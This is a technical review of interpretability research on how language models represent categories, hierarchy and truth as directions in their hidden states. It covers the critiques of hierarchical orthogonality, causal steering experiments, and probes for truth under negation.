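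High dimension doesn't explain hierarchical orthogonality as easily, because the test compares a parent vector p with the difference c − p, which contains p, where c is the child vector. If p and c are unrelated, perpendicular and equal in length, then (c − p) · p = −‖p‖², and the cosine between c − p and p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. In the revised version of their work, Park and colleagues replaced each true parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosines were far from 0.

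**Shared words.** A subtler accident comes from the words that parent and child have in common. The critique gives the example of a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, whose whitened vectors are all perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its members, then

ℓ_blegg · ℓ_lant = 1/3 and ℓ_blegg · ℓ_blegg = 1/3

so ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 0. (The critique uses sums in place of averages, which gives −2, but rescaling repairs the example.) The made-up taxonomy passes the test perfectly, although it reflects nothing about language. Park and colleagues derive the same result for any parent whose words include the child's.

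Real vocabularies have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. It can still bring them close enough that the cosines are near 0 regardless of what the words mean. This happened in Gemma, where the cosines stayed near 0 after Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words.

Estimating each category from its own random 70% of words removed the accident, because a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The shuffled vectors then gave cosines of around −0.2, close to the values expected for unrelated word vectors (−0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words, and −0.16 if it has a quarter). The cosines for the original vectors stayed near 0.

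The critique is too strong in calling the orthogonality trivial, but it was right that the first version lacked the baselines to show otherwise, as Park accepted. The orthogonality remains after the split because words of the same category share a component that can be recovered from any large sample of them.

Park also recomputed the critics' emotion example. The cosine between sadness and the difference of sadness and joy was 0.68 rather than near 0. The results differed because the original plot had not estimated a vector for joy. The cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22. On Park and colleagues' account, sadness and joy share a component because both are emotions, so they don't point in opposite directions as the critics expected. Bird and mammal similarly have a cosine of 0.5 in the small case.

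### How prediction produces directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why a network trained to predict the next token would represent a concept as a direction. In their theory, every token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some of them and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves sex open, so the next word may be "king" or "queen".

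For a context with hidden state h, the model's log-odds between two tokens are the dot product of h with the difference of their output vectors:

ln [p(king) / p(queen)] = h · (γ(king) − γ(queen))

Suppose the model has learned that, when the context gives no information about sex, the log-odds between "king" and "queen" and between "man" and "woman" depend only on how common each sex is. The two log-odds are then equal in those contexts. The vector differences "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" therefore have the same dot product with every hidden state from those contexts, so they agree in all the directions those hidden states span. They are parallel at least within that part of the space.

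Odds are unlikely to match exactly in real text, where concepts depend on each other. Jiang and colleagues' other argument doesn't require matching odds. When a context settles the sex, one word of each pair should have a probability near 0. The difference vector therefore has to act as a classifier, giving a large positive score in male contexts and a large negative one in female contexts. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is known to push such a classifier toward the direction with the widest margin between the two groups. That direction depends only on the contexts, so the difference vectors for all the word pairs end up pointing the same way.

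The proof holds the contexts' vectors fixed and simplifies the training objective, so its setup differs considerably from how people train real models. Simulated data from the theory did produce linear directions, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed some of its predictions in LLaMA-2. If they are right, linear directions are a by-product of learning conditional probabilities and don't depend on a particular architecture.

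### Hierarchy from word counts

In May 2026 a simpler explanation appeared for the hierarchical case. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to occur close together in text. They measure this by

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. M_ij is 0 if the words meet only as often as chance would have it. In English Wikipedia, its average falls roughly exponentially as the distance between the words in WordNet grows.

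Word2vec, a 2013 method, gives each word a single vector learned from the words around it. The dot product of two word2vec vectors is close to M_ij, so the geometry of the vectors follows from the eigenvectors of M. These are patterns across words that M rescales without changing their shape. Patterns with larger eigenvalues account for more of the variation between word vectors.

Take four words: bird, fish, flower and tree. Let M be 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two words on the same branch (bird and fish, or flower and tree) and 0.2 for words on different branches. The eigenvectors are:

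| Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | nothing |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.1 | animals from plants |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | bird from fish |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | flower from tree |

The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the fine ones because 0.5 is larger than 0.2, meaning that words for birds occur with words for fish more than with words for trees. Nava and Wyart prove this for symmetric trees in general. Swapping the two branches below any node leaves all the distances unchanged, so each eigenvector either has the same value for all words at a given level or contrasts the two sides of one split. If M is positive and falls with distance, the leading contrasts are ordered from coarse to fine.

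The same numbers produce hierarchical orthogonality. Suppose "animal" consists of many bird words and equally many fish words, with dot products of 0.5 within each group and 0.2 across them. The average animal vector then has a dot product of about (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35 with both the average bird vector and itself, so the difference between the two averages is perpendicular to the animal average, whichever words go into them. This is exact only because the two groups have the same size and the same internal dot product, which real categories rarely do.

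Nava and Wyart built word2vec-style vectors directly from Wikipedia counts and sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word. They then compared each tree's leading eigenvectors with the predicted ones. The two matched much more closely than in a baseline with shuffled words, and the same was true for the output vectors of Gemma 2B.

They also ran Park and colleagues' own test, including the separate 70% samples, on vectors built only from the fitted curve relating M to distance. The cosines were close to 0, as they were for Gemma, and choosing random parents moved them well away from 0. Even without noise, the cosines were not exactly 0. The separate samples had ruled out shared words as an explanation, but not co-occurrence, because co-occurrence gives the words in a category a real common component.

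Exact right angles don't matter much. Random fluctuations in the counts can mix contrasts of the same level, but they tilt a well-separated contrast by roughly the noise divided by the gap between eigenvalues, in radians. In the four-word example, noise of 0.06 and a gap of 0.6 would tilt the split between animals and plants by about 6 degrees, which would still separate the two groups. The coarse-to-fine pattern appears in Gemma with or without whitening, so it is a more robust finding than the right angles, which need whitening.

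Nava and Wyart show that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry, but not that it is the cause in Gemma. Their theory covers word2vec-style vectors, not the training of transformers, and they left out ambiguous words. Still, vectors made from a table of word counts pass the test, even though the table contains no rule that members inherit the properties of their category and can't be used to answer a question about sparrows. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that a model will infer facts about sparrows from facts about birds.

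### What single vectors leave out

Counts of word pairs don't account for all the structure in a language model. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 models of 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. The models' representations of how words relate in context were much more similar to each other than to those of word2vec or a similar method, and scrambling the contexts reduced this similarity. Context moved each word's representation in its own direction, so one fixed vector per category misses some of the structure. The paper did not test hierarchy, and subtler statistics of text than pairwise counts could still explain what the models share.

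Evidence from hidden states is mixed. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found the perpendicular pattern at every layer, on average, across 44 vision and language models. The differences between siblings and their parent also pointed away from each other, with a cosine of about −0.30. But the paper represents each concept by the average of its members, and averaging alone can produce both results. If a parent is the average of four equally distinct children, the children's differences from it sum to zero, which makes their average cosine −1/3. Without the split samples that Park and colleagues used, it is hard to tell how much of the pattern is not due to averaging.

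*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that inner layers represent hierarchy in low-dimensional subspaces that mostly differ between subject areas. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) find that scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard overlap in the middle layers of Llama models, and that steering a model along one scale shifts its answers on the others in proportion to the overlap.

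Hierarchical orthogonality fails most clearly in mathematics, where definitions determine which concept includes which. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested it by applying Park and colleagues' estimator to hidden states that two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, produced from texts about mathematical concepts. The different setup may explain part of the failure, because these concepts have names of several tokens and Gangloff defined them by texts instead of lists of words.

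Gangloff also tested ordinary concept vectors, each the average hidden state for texts about one concept minus the average over all concepts. They reflected how close two concepts were, but not which one included the other. Word statistics from the same texts captured closeness at least as well, and once Gangloff controlled for these statistics, the concept vectors no longer reflected closeness.

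Unlike closeness, inheritance works in only one direction. What is true of all birds is true of sparrows, but what is true of sparrows may not be true of all birds. The models did have information about this direction, since a probe on their hidden states could tell whether a particular object was an instance of a particular structure. The same kind of probe on word statistics failed. Measuring only the averaged concept vectors would have missed the part of the structure that inheritance depends on.

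## Testing whether category structure drives inheritance answers

To find out whether category directions affect a model's answers, researchers need to ask questions that the model can't answer from memory, and to change its hidden states to see whether the answers change accordingly. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) did both in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*.

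### Questions about invented properties

The experiment tested four instruction-tuned models (2 to 9 billion parameters) on questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Since "daxable" is an invented word, a model can answer only from what it has learned about dogs and corgis.

A model could correctly extend a property from dogs to corgis because the two are similar, without using a taxonomy. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. If people relied only on category membership, they would extend the property to both equally readily.

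To separate the two explanations, Rodriguez and colleagues paired each category with its members and with an equal number of non-members. Half of the non-members were as similar to the category as possible, and half were as dissimilar as possible. On one measure, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82), and cabinets are much less similar (0.08). The researchers built one set of 4,032 pairs for each of two similarity measures. One compares word-sense vectors derived from text. The other, SPoSE, is based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects.

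The models answered correctly for 84% to 90% of the pairs in the word-sense set and 79% to 85% in the SPoSE set, compared with 50% for guessing. When the question switched to a different invented property, they answered no in 83% to 98% of cases, so they weren't just answering yes whenever two nouns were related.

However, the probability of a yes also rose with similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.42 for word senses and 0.59 to 0.68 for SPoSE. These figures overstate the effect, because members are on average more similar to their category than non-members are, so even a model that used only the taxonomy would show a positive correlation. Comparing members only with members, and non-members only with non-members, removes most of this problem. Within each group, more similar pairs still got a higher probability of yes. But at all levels of similarity, the average probability was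 mostly above 0.5 for members and seldom above 0.5 for non-members. The answers therefore depend mainly on membership, and less on similarity.

The models were worse at respecting the direction of the inference. When Rodriguez and colleagues reversed the pairs, asking whether birds are daxable if robins are, Gemma 2 9B switched from yes to no in 49% of cases and Gemma 2 2B in 24%. Some of the remaining yes answers may be reasonable guesses, since people also generalize from robins to birds. A different prompt also raised Gemma 2 2B's rate of switching to 55%. Evaluators should still include reversed pairs, because a model that answers yes for any category and member, in either order, would pass a test that uses only the original pairs.

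### Swapping the part that carries membership

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the hidden state that encodes the judgment "B is a kind of A". They used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The method starts from a small causal model that the researcher writes. Here, that causal model outputs yes if B is a kind of A and the two properties match.

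The researcher takes two questions, for example one about birds and orchids (the base) and one about birds and robins (the source), and runs the model on both. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the procedure, the researcher rotates both hidden states, copies some of the rotated coordinates from the source into the base, rotates the result back and lets the model finish. This amounts to

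h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P projects onto the subspace spanned by the copied coordinates. If that subspace carries membership, the answer about orchids should change from no to yes. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make this happen as often as possible on training pairs. Rodriguez and colleagues used a version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many coordinates to copy.

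The rotation matters because a model may spread one variable over many numbers. Suppose membership depends on the sum of two numbers, the base is (0, 2) and the source is (4, 0). Copying only the first number from the source into the base gives a sum of 6, and copying only the second gives 0. Replacing the base's component along the direction (1, 1) with the source's gives (1, 3), which has the source's sum of 4 and keeps the base's difference between the two numbers.

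At the best location in each model, 80% to 90% of swaps on held-out pairs produced the answer that the causal model predicted. Swaps worked at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B, but had little effect at the first noun. This is expected because the model processes text from left to right and can't relate orchids to birds before it reaches "orchids".

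Since the search involves training, it could produce an effect the model doesn't normally have. As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with the unrelated words "chart" and "view" and trained again, and the scores were always lower. Like a linear probe, the method can miss nonlinear structure. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines this kind of causal claim relative to the family of maps a researcher allows.

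Rodriguez and colleagues next tested the swaps only on pairs where similarity and membership conflict, such as birds with penguins and birds with bees. The best scores fell from 0.80–0.85 to 0.63–0.67 with SPoSE, and from 0.86–0.90 to 0.81–0.85 with word senses. They conclude that the models' representations of taxonomy and similarity are fundamentally entangled.

A simpler explanation for the drop is that a swap may just transfer the model's classification of category membership, including its errors. The scores on the balanced pairs nearly matched the models' own accuracy, which fits this explanation. Similarity explains many of those errors, so they would be more common among the conflicting pairs. Under either explanation, the search didn't find a variable for category membership that is unaffected by similarity.

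The subspace did carry some information about direction. In Gemma 2 9B, swaps at the second noun that had changed the answer from no to yes also did so for only 7% to 8% of the reversed questions, compared with 71% to 77% in Gemma 2 2B. The larger model's subspace therefore distinguishes "robins are birds" from "birds are robins", which Gangloff's averaged concept vectors for mathematics did not do.

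### Where the groups come from

Similarity and taxonomy are hard to separate because members of a category share properties. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) studied how taxonomy could emerge from similarity. They arranged eight made-up entities in a binary tree and attached two made-up properties to each branching point. Entities in the same pair shared six properties, those in neighboring pairs shared four, and all others shared two. The training text stated each entity's properties but never mentioned categories.

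Sobotka and colleagues mixed these sentences into the continued pretraining of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They also gave one entity an extra property that they withheld from its partner. The models then gave the partner a higher probability of having this property than of having comparable properties of more distant entities. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference disappeared.

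Training on the new sentences also changed the hidden states. Clustering them afterwards recovered the whole tree in OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it in Pythia 160M, which it had not done before. Shared properties were therefore enough to produce both a taxonomy in the hidden states and answers that follow it. But because Sobotka and colleagues changed the data and not the hidden states, this doesn't establish that the hidden taxonomy produces the answers. Both could be separate effects of the same training text.

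With the same amount of data, larger models generalized less along the taxonomy. They also memorized individual facts faster, which may have left less pressure to group the entities. Developers usually increase data along with model size, so this result may not apply to ordinary large models. But it does mean a model can recall facts about the members of a category well and still generalize poorly between them.

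### Reading a parent and changing it

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Sakata, Ito and colleagues, directly tests whether models use the category information that researchers can read from their hidden states. It covers four models and five subject areas, with hierarchies that run, for example, from Tokyo to Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia. It includes only items whose parent the model already picks correctly in a multiple-choice question.

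The method starts with the hidden state s of a child, such as Tokyo, at an earlier layer and the hidden state o of its parent, Japan, at a later layer. The model's computation from s to o is nonlinear, but a linear map approximates it for small changes in s:

o ≈ Ws + b

Sakata and colleagues average this map over eight examples. They then invert it, keeping only the most important 128 to 256 dimensions, to translate each parent back into the space of its children. They average the results over the children of parent c and scale the average to length 1 to get a direction v_c. For example, a city's hidden state can have a larger or smaller component along the direction for "part of Japan".

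Their Accuracy score measures decodability. It is the share of children for which the correct parent has the largest dot product v_c · h. Their Causality score measures steering. At every layer, they change the child's hidden state by

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

and count a success if the new parent's probability now exceeds the old one's. They fit the map on some branches of each hierarchy and test it on others, for example fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa.

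Each cell below gives Accuracy, then Causality:

| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.69, 0.14 | 0.92, 0.69 | 0.96, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.64 | 0.96, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77, 0.55 | 0.62, 0.19 | 0.92, 0.46 | 0.98, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.12 | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.90, 0.46 | 0.80, 0.12 |

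Accuracy and Causality differ most clearly for Qwen3 14B on organisms, where the method reads the right parent 80% of the time (Accuracy) but steers successfully only 12% of the time (Causality). An evaluator could not predict this from Accuracy alone, since Qwen3 8B has nearly the same Accuracy and almost three times the Causality. Weaker steering doesn't explain the gap, because Sakata and colleagues tuned the steering strength β separately for each model, and Qwen3 14B had the highest value.

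The wording of the question partly explains the low score on organisms. The scores above come from multiple-choice prompts. With prompts that ask the model to complete a sentence, even a crude method that uses the average hidden state of each parent's children steered Qwen3 14B on organisms in 54% of cases, up from 15%. So the low score means that these directions had little control over the model's multiple-choice answers, not that the model makes no use of category information about organisms.

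Shuffling the parent labels at test time reduced Accuracy from between 0.74 and 0.84 to below 0.02, so the method recovers the particular parent and not just the level of the hierarchy. The fitted directions steered Llama 3.1 8B in 56% of cases, compared with 35% for a standard linear classifier and about 0.1% for random directions of the same length.

The steering was not very specific. When Sakata and colleagues applied an edit meant for one pair of parents to a child of a third parent, Llama 3.1 8B lost 21% of its correct answers. The success criterion is also lenient, because the new parent only has to rank above the old one. In a separate test on this model, the new parent became the top choice in just 31% of cases.

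A map fitted on one subject area often decodes parents well in another, but steering with it there mostly fails, and for some pairs of subjects it almost never works. A single map for all five areas shows a milder form of the same pattern. On Llama 3.1 8B, Accuracy fell from 0.75 with separate maps to 0.66 with the single map, while Causality fell further, from 0.56 to 0.36. A probe that works on many topics may therefore rely on cues that have little effect on the answers.

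Instruction tuning can also weaken the link. The instruction-tuned Llama models scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower in Accuracy and 0.07 to 0.10 lower in Causality than their base versions.

### Moving a city to another country

If steering is coherent, related answers have to fit the edited one. A model that treats Tokyo as a French city should also place it in Western Europe and in Europe. A model that treats Tokyo as a Chinese city should still place it in Eastern Asia and in Asia. Sakata and colleagues edited only the country and then asked separate questions about the country, region and continent. This is the closest of their tests to property inheritance, although it checks membership in increasingly large categories rather than properties such as having feathers.

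These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on 361 places. Labels marked "Kept" should stay the same, and the others should change.

| New country | Method | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | Linear map | 0.42 | 0.85 kept | 0.85 kept |
| In the same region | Averaging | 0.29 | 0.87 kept | 0.87 kept |
| In another region of the continent | Linear map | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.85 kept |
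| In another region of the continent | Averaging | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.86 kept |
| On another continent | Linear map | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| On another continent | Averaging | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Averaging scores highest for keeping labels, but this is a sign that the edit is weak, since an edit that does nothing also leaves every correct answer in place. Without any edit, the models kept between 59% and 100% of the labels, depending on the subject and level. Keeping labels counts in an edit's favor only if the labels that should change also do. The linear map does better when both are considered, because it kept 85% of the labels and changed about twice as many as averaging when the new country was on another continent.

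Across all five subject areas, 65% of the attempted changes in Llama 3.1 8B failed, and in 86% of those failures the model's top choice was the same as before the edit.

In the last rows of the table, the edit targeted only the country, yet the continent changed in 63% of cases and the country in 30%. The questions concern the same places, so in at least 33% of cases the model scored the new continent above the old one but did not score the new country above the old one. In effect, it placed Tokyo in Europe but still in Japan. For Qwen3 14B, the continent changed in 51% of cases and the country in 2%, so this happened in at least 49% of cases. An evaluator who asked only about continents would have counted these edits as successes.

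The way category vectors add up may explain this. Suppose the direction for France consists of a part shared by all European countries plus a part specific to France, and the direction for Japan consists of an Asian part plus a Japanese part. Then

France − Japan = (Europe − Asia) + (French part − Japanese part)

and the edit pushes the continent directly. In China − Japan the Asian parts cancel, so the continent stays the same. The right continent can therefore follow from the geometry of the edit, without the model inferring it from the country. Sakata and colleagues don't claim that the change passes through each level in turn, and their results don't establish that it does.

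Researchers who edit facts permanently, by changing a model's weights, have faced a similar problem. The RippleEdits benchmark checks whether a model's other answers change accordingly when a researcher edits one fact. *PropMEND* (2025) separates questions whose answers should change from those whose answers should not, as Sakata and colleagues do. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of changing who the musician Prince's sibling is. The model should then give a new answer for the sibling's profession. It should also give a new answer for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded the label. Its answer for Prince's mother should stay the same.

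In *SUIT* (2025), three editing methods got 19% to 26% of the logical consequences right over 100 edits. They got 26% to 50% right on questions like the one about the sibling's profession, and none on questions like the one about the record label's founder. Two of the methods scored 100% when the question used another name for the same person. The edits changed the model's answers about Prince under any name, but mostly did not change its answers to questions that require a further step.

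### Trees that exist only in the prompt

Models learned the hierarchies described above during training. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested hierarchies that were new to the model and given in the prompt. They used small binary trees of three or seven randomly numbered nodes and asked models to write out the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes by way of a third. Memorized facts can't help, because the numbers mean nothing outside the prompt.

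Dawes and colleagues fitted one probe to predict the distance between two nodes in the tree and another to predict a node's depth. The two probes defined a six-dimensional subspace of the hidden state. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the probes predicted distance and depth better when the model's path was correct. The researchers then removed the subspace at layer 31 and had the model answer again.

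Removing the hierarchical subspace sharply reduced the model's accuracy on the paths it had originally got right. Removing the six directions along which its hidden states varied most during its written reasoning reduced accuracy about as much, and removing the six along which the states for the path's nodes varied most reduced it somewhat more. The hierarchical subspace therefore matters for the task, but the experiment doesn't show that it matters because it encodes hierarchy. Removing any six directions with a lot of variation might have a similar effect.

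The results on more natural tasks were mixed. For school mathematics problems, Dawes and colleagues used another language model to identify which reasoning steps depended on which others. Removing the distance subspace lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 points on problems it had solved, compared with 2.7 points for a random subspace of the same size. For an older chat model, accuracy fell by 33.8 points with the distance subspace removed and 6.2 with a random one removed.

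The reasoning model answered 33 of 82 questions about the common ancestor of two nodes correctly both before and after the ablation, so total accuracy showed no effect. But the model lost 16 correct answers and gained 16 others. Removing a random subspace instead made it lose only 9 correct answers. Ablation studies should therefore report how many individual answers change, as well as the overall score.

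### What interventions add to geometry

Models with almost the same category geometry can differ in how well they use it. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven text-only models with versions trained further on images. They applied Park and colleagues' method to the output vectors and compared how similar each model made pairs of categories. The rank correlation of these similarities between each text-only model and its image-trained version was between 0.95 and 0.99.

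Yet in six of the seven pairs, the image-trained model did better on questions that required category knowledge, even though the questions contained only text. A question might describe a scene with a dog and ask whether there are any mammals in it. In most pairs, the two models did about equally well on direct questions, such as whether a cat is an animal, so the difference seems to lie in applying the knowledge. The geometry did differ somewhat within pairs, and the two pairs with the most noticeable improvement had the lowest correlations. Still, an evaluator who looked only at the output vectors would have had little reason to expect a difference.

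The layers with the clearest geometry can also be the wrong ones to edit. Sakata and colleagues' edits worked in 56% of cases when applied to every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and in 40% when applied only to layers 1 to 10, but in 4% at layers 12 to 21 and 0.2% at layers 21 to 30. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found the same pattern in how Llama 3 8B separates numbers by how many digits they have. Changing the category direction shifted the model's confidence by 0.62 at layer 5 but by only 0.06 at layer 23, close to where the geometry was clearest. Editing a token in the later layers may come too late because the model has already copied the information to other tokens.

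A result for one model also does not necessarily carry over to another. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) looked for relations such as the one between a category and its members in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3.1, then patched the features that its probes ranked highest. Only Llama 3.1 showed strong effects, both when the patch added the features and when it removed them.

Interventions show that category information affects answers about inheritance and membership in the models tested, which geometry alone can't establish. The effect is often weak, depends on the subject and the wording, and can leave a model with contradictory answers. None of these experiments changed hierarchical orthogonality while leaving the rest of the model alone, so whether orthogonality contributes to inheritance is still unknown.

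## Checking whether a truth direction survives negation and new topics

A contradiction is a conflict between truth values, so how a model represents truth should matter more directly for consistency than how it represents categories. If true and false statements separated along one direction, and a statement and its negation always fell on opposite sides, the hidden states would already encode a consistent set of truth values. It is easy to find a direction that separates the true and false statements in one set, but much harder to find one that still works when the statements contain "not" or concern a different topic.

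*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model might develop a truth direction. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, so working out whether a text has been accurate so far helps predict the rest. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on data with this property. It memorized individual facts within a few training steps, and only much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which reduced its prediction error.

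### Fitting a direction to labelled statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". The simplest way to fit a truth direction is to subtract the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

Logistic regression can classify better than this difference of means but give a different direction. Suppose truth moves the hidden state along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature, such as formality, moves it along (1, 1). True statements then lie at (1, 0) + c(1, 1) and false ones at (−1, 0) + c(1, 1), where the formality c is spread evenly from −2 to 2. The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the truth direction, but it misclassifies a very formal false statement at (1, 2). Logistic regression approaches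 the direction with the widest margin, (1, −1), which gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1. But (1, −1) equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), so steering along it would also make the statement less formal.

### Fitting a direction without labels

Labels are only available where people know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) that needs none. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. Finally, it fits a linear probe p to minimize

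L = [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

averaged over all pairs. The first term rewards the coherence rule P(S) + P(not-S) = 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, since probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25 while 0.9 and 0.1 cost only 0.01. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call these terms incoherence and indecisiveness, and extend the first to larger sets of related statements.

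The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported accuracy for the better of the two labelings. Across five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted for favoring one label) and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to recover correct information from the model even when the model's answers were wrong.

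### Why imposed coherence proves little

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss. Take the property of mentioning an animal:

| Question | Right answer | p for "Yes" | p for "No" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
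| Are trout mammals? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is Rome in Spain? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This probe is perfectly coherent and fully confident, and it is right half the time.

The theorem doesn't establish that a linear probe can express such a property or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word every time. Whether a probe did this depended only on its random starting weights. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

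The coherence term may contribute little to the method's success. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that a method without it is 97% to 98% as effective. That method uses the same pairs of texts and takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most.

Adding more logical rules, as Hess and Levine propose, would not solve the problem. Any assignment of true or false to the basic statements is logically consistent if every negation, conjunction and disjunction is worked out from it, whether the assignment reflects the facts, the plot of a novel or Alice's opinions.

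An evaluator who fits a probe with this loss therefore can't cite the probe's coherence as a finding about the model. The same is true of a probe fitted to labelled statements and their negations, because each statement and its negation already have opposite labels. Fitting the probe only to affirmative statements and then testing it on negated ones is more informative.

### What "not" does to a truth direction

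Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran this test on LLaMA 30B with small neural network classifiers, following earlier work by Azaria and Mitchell. A classifier trained on the model's last layer, using six other topics, got 82.6% of scientific facts right but only 40.8% of their negations. It would have scored about 17% on the negations if it had ignored "not", so the word had some effect on the hidden states, but not enough to reliably reverse the classifier's answer. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53% to 60%, depending on the layer. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned another feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

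Marks and Tegmark suggest what that feature might be. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, and they remain so in "Paris is not in France". In affirmative sentences about cities, association goes with truth, while in negated ones it goes with falsehood. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned a similar idea into a two-dimensional account. In their account, a general direction g separates true from false in all statements, and a polarity-sensitive direction s does so with its sign reversed in negated statements. The truth direction is then g + s for affirmative statements and g − s for negated ones. Their dot product is

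(g + s) · (g − s) = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖²

so the two are perpendicular if g and s are equally strong. They point in nearly opposite directions if s is much stronger, and in nearly the same direction if g is.

The table shows what happens to a probe fitted only to affirmative statements. In this example, g and s are perpendicular, and both have length 1 unless one is stronger, in which case the stronger one has length 2. A positive score means "true".

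| Statement | Truth | Score if s is stronger | Score if equal | Score if g is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in France | false | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | −3 | 0 | 3 |

All three probes look perfect on affirmative statements. On negated ones, the first is always wrong, the second doesn't separate true statements from false ones, and the third is always right.

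Marks and Tegmark observed all three patterns. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were roughly perpendicular around layer 12 and aligned in later layers. Statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter one. We would expect this if g becomes stronger relative to s in deeper layers and larger models.

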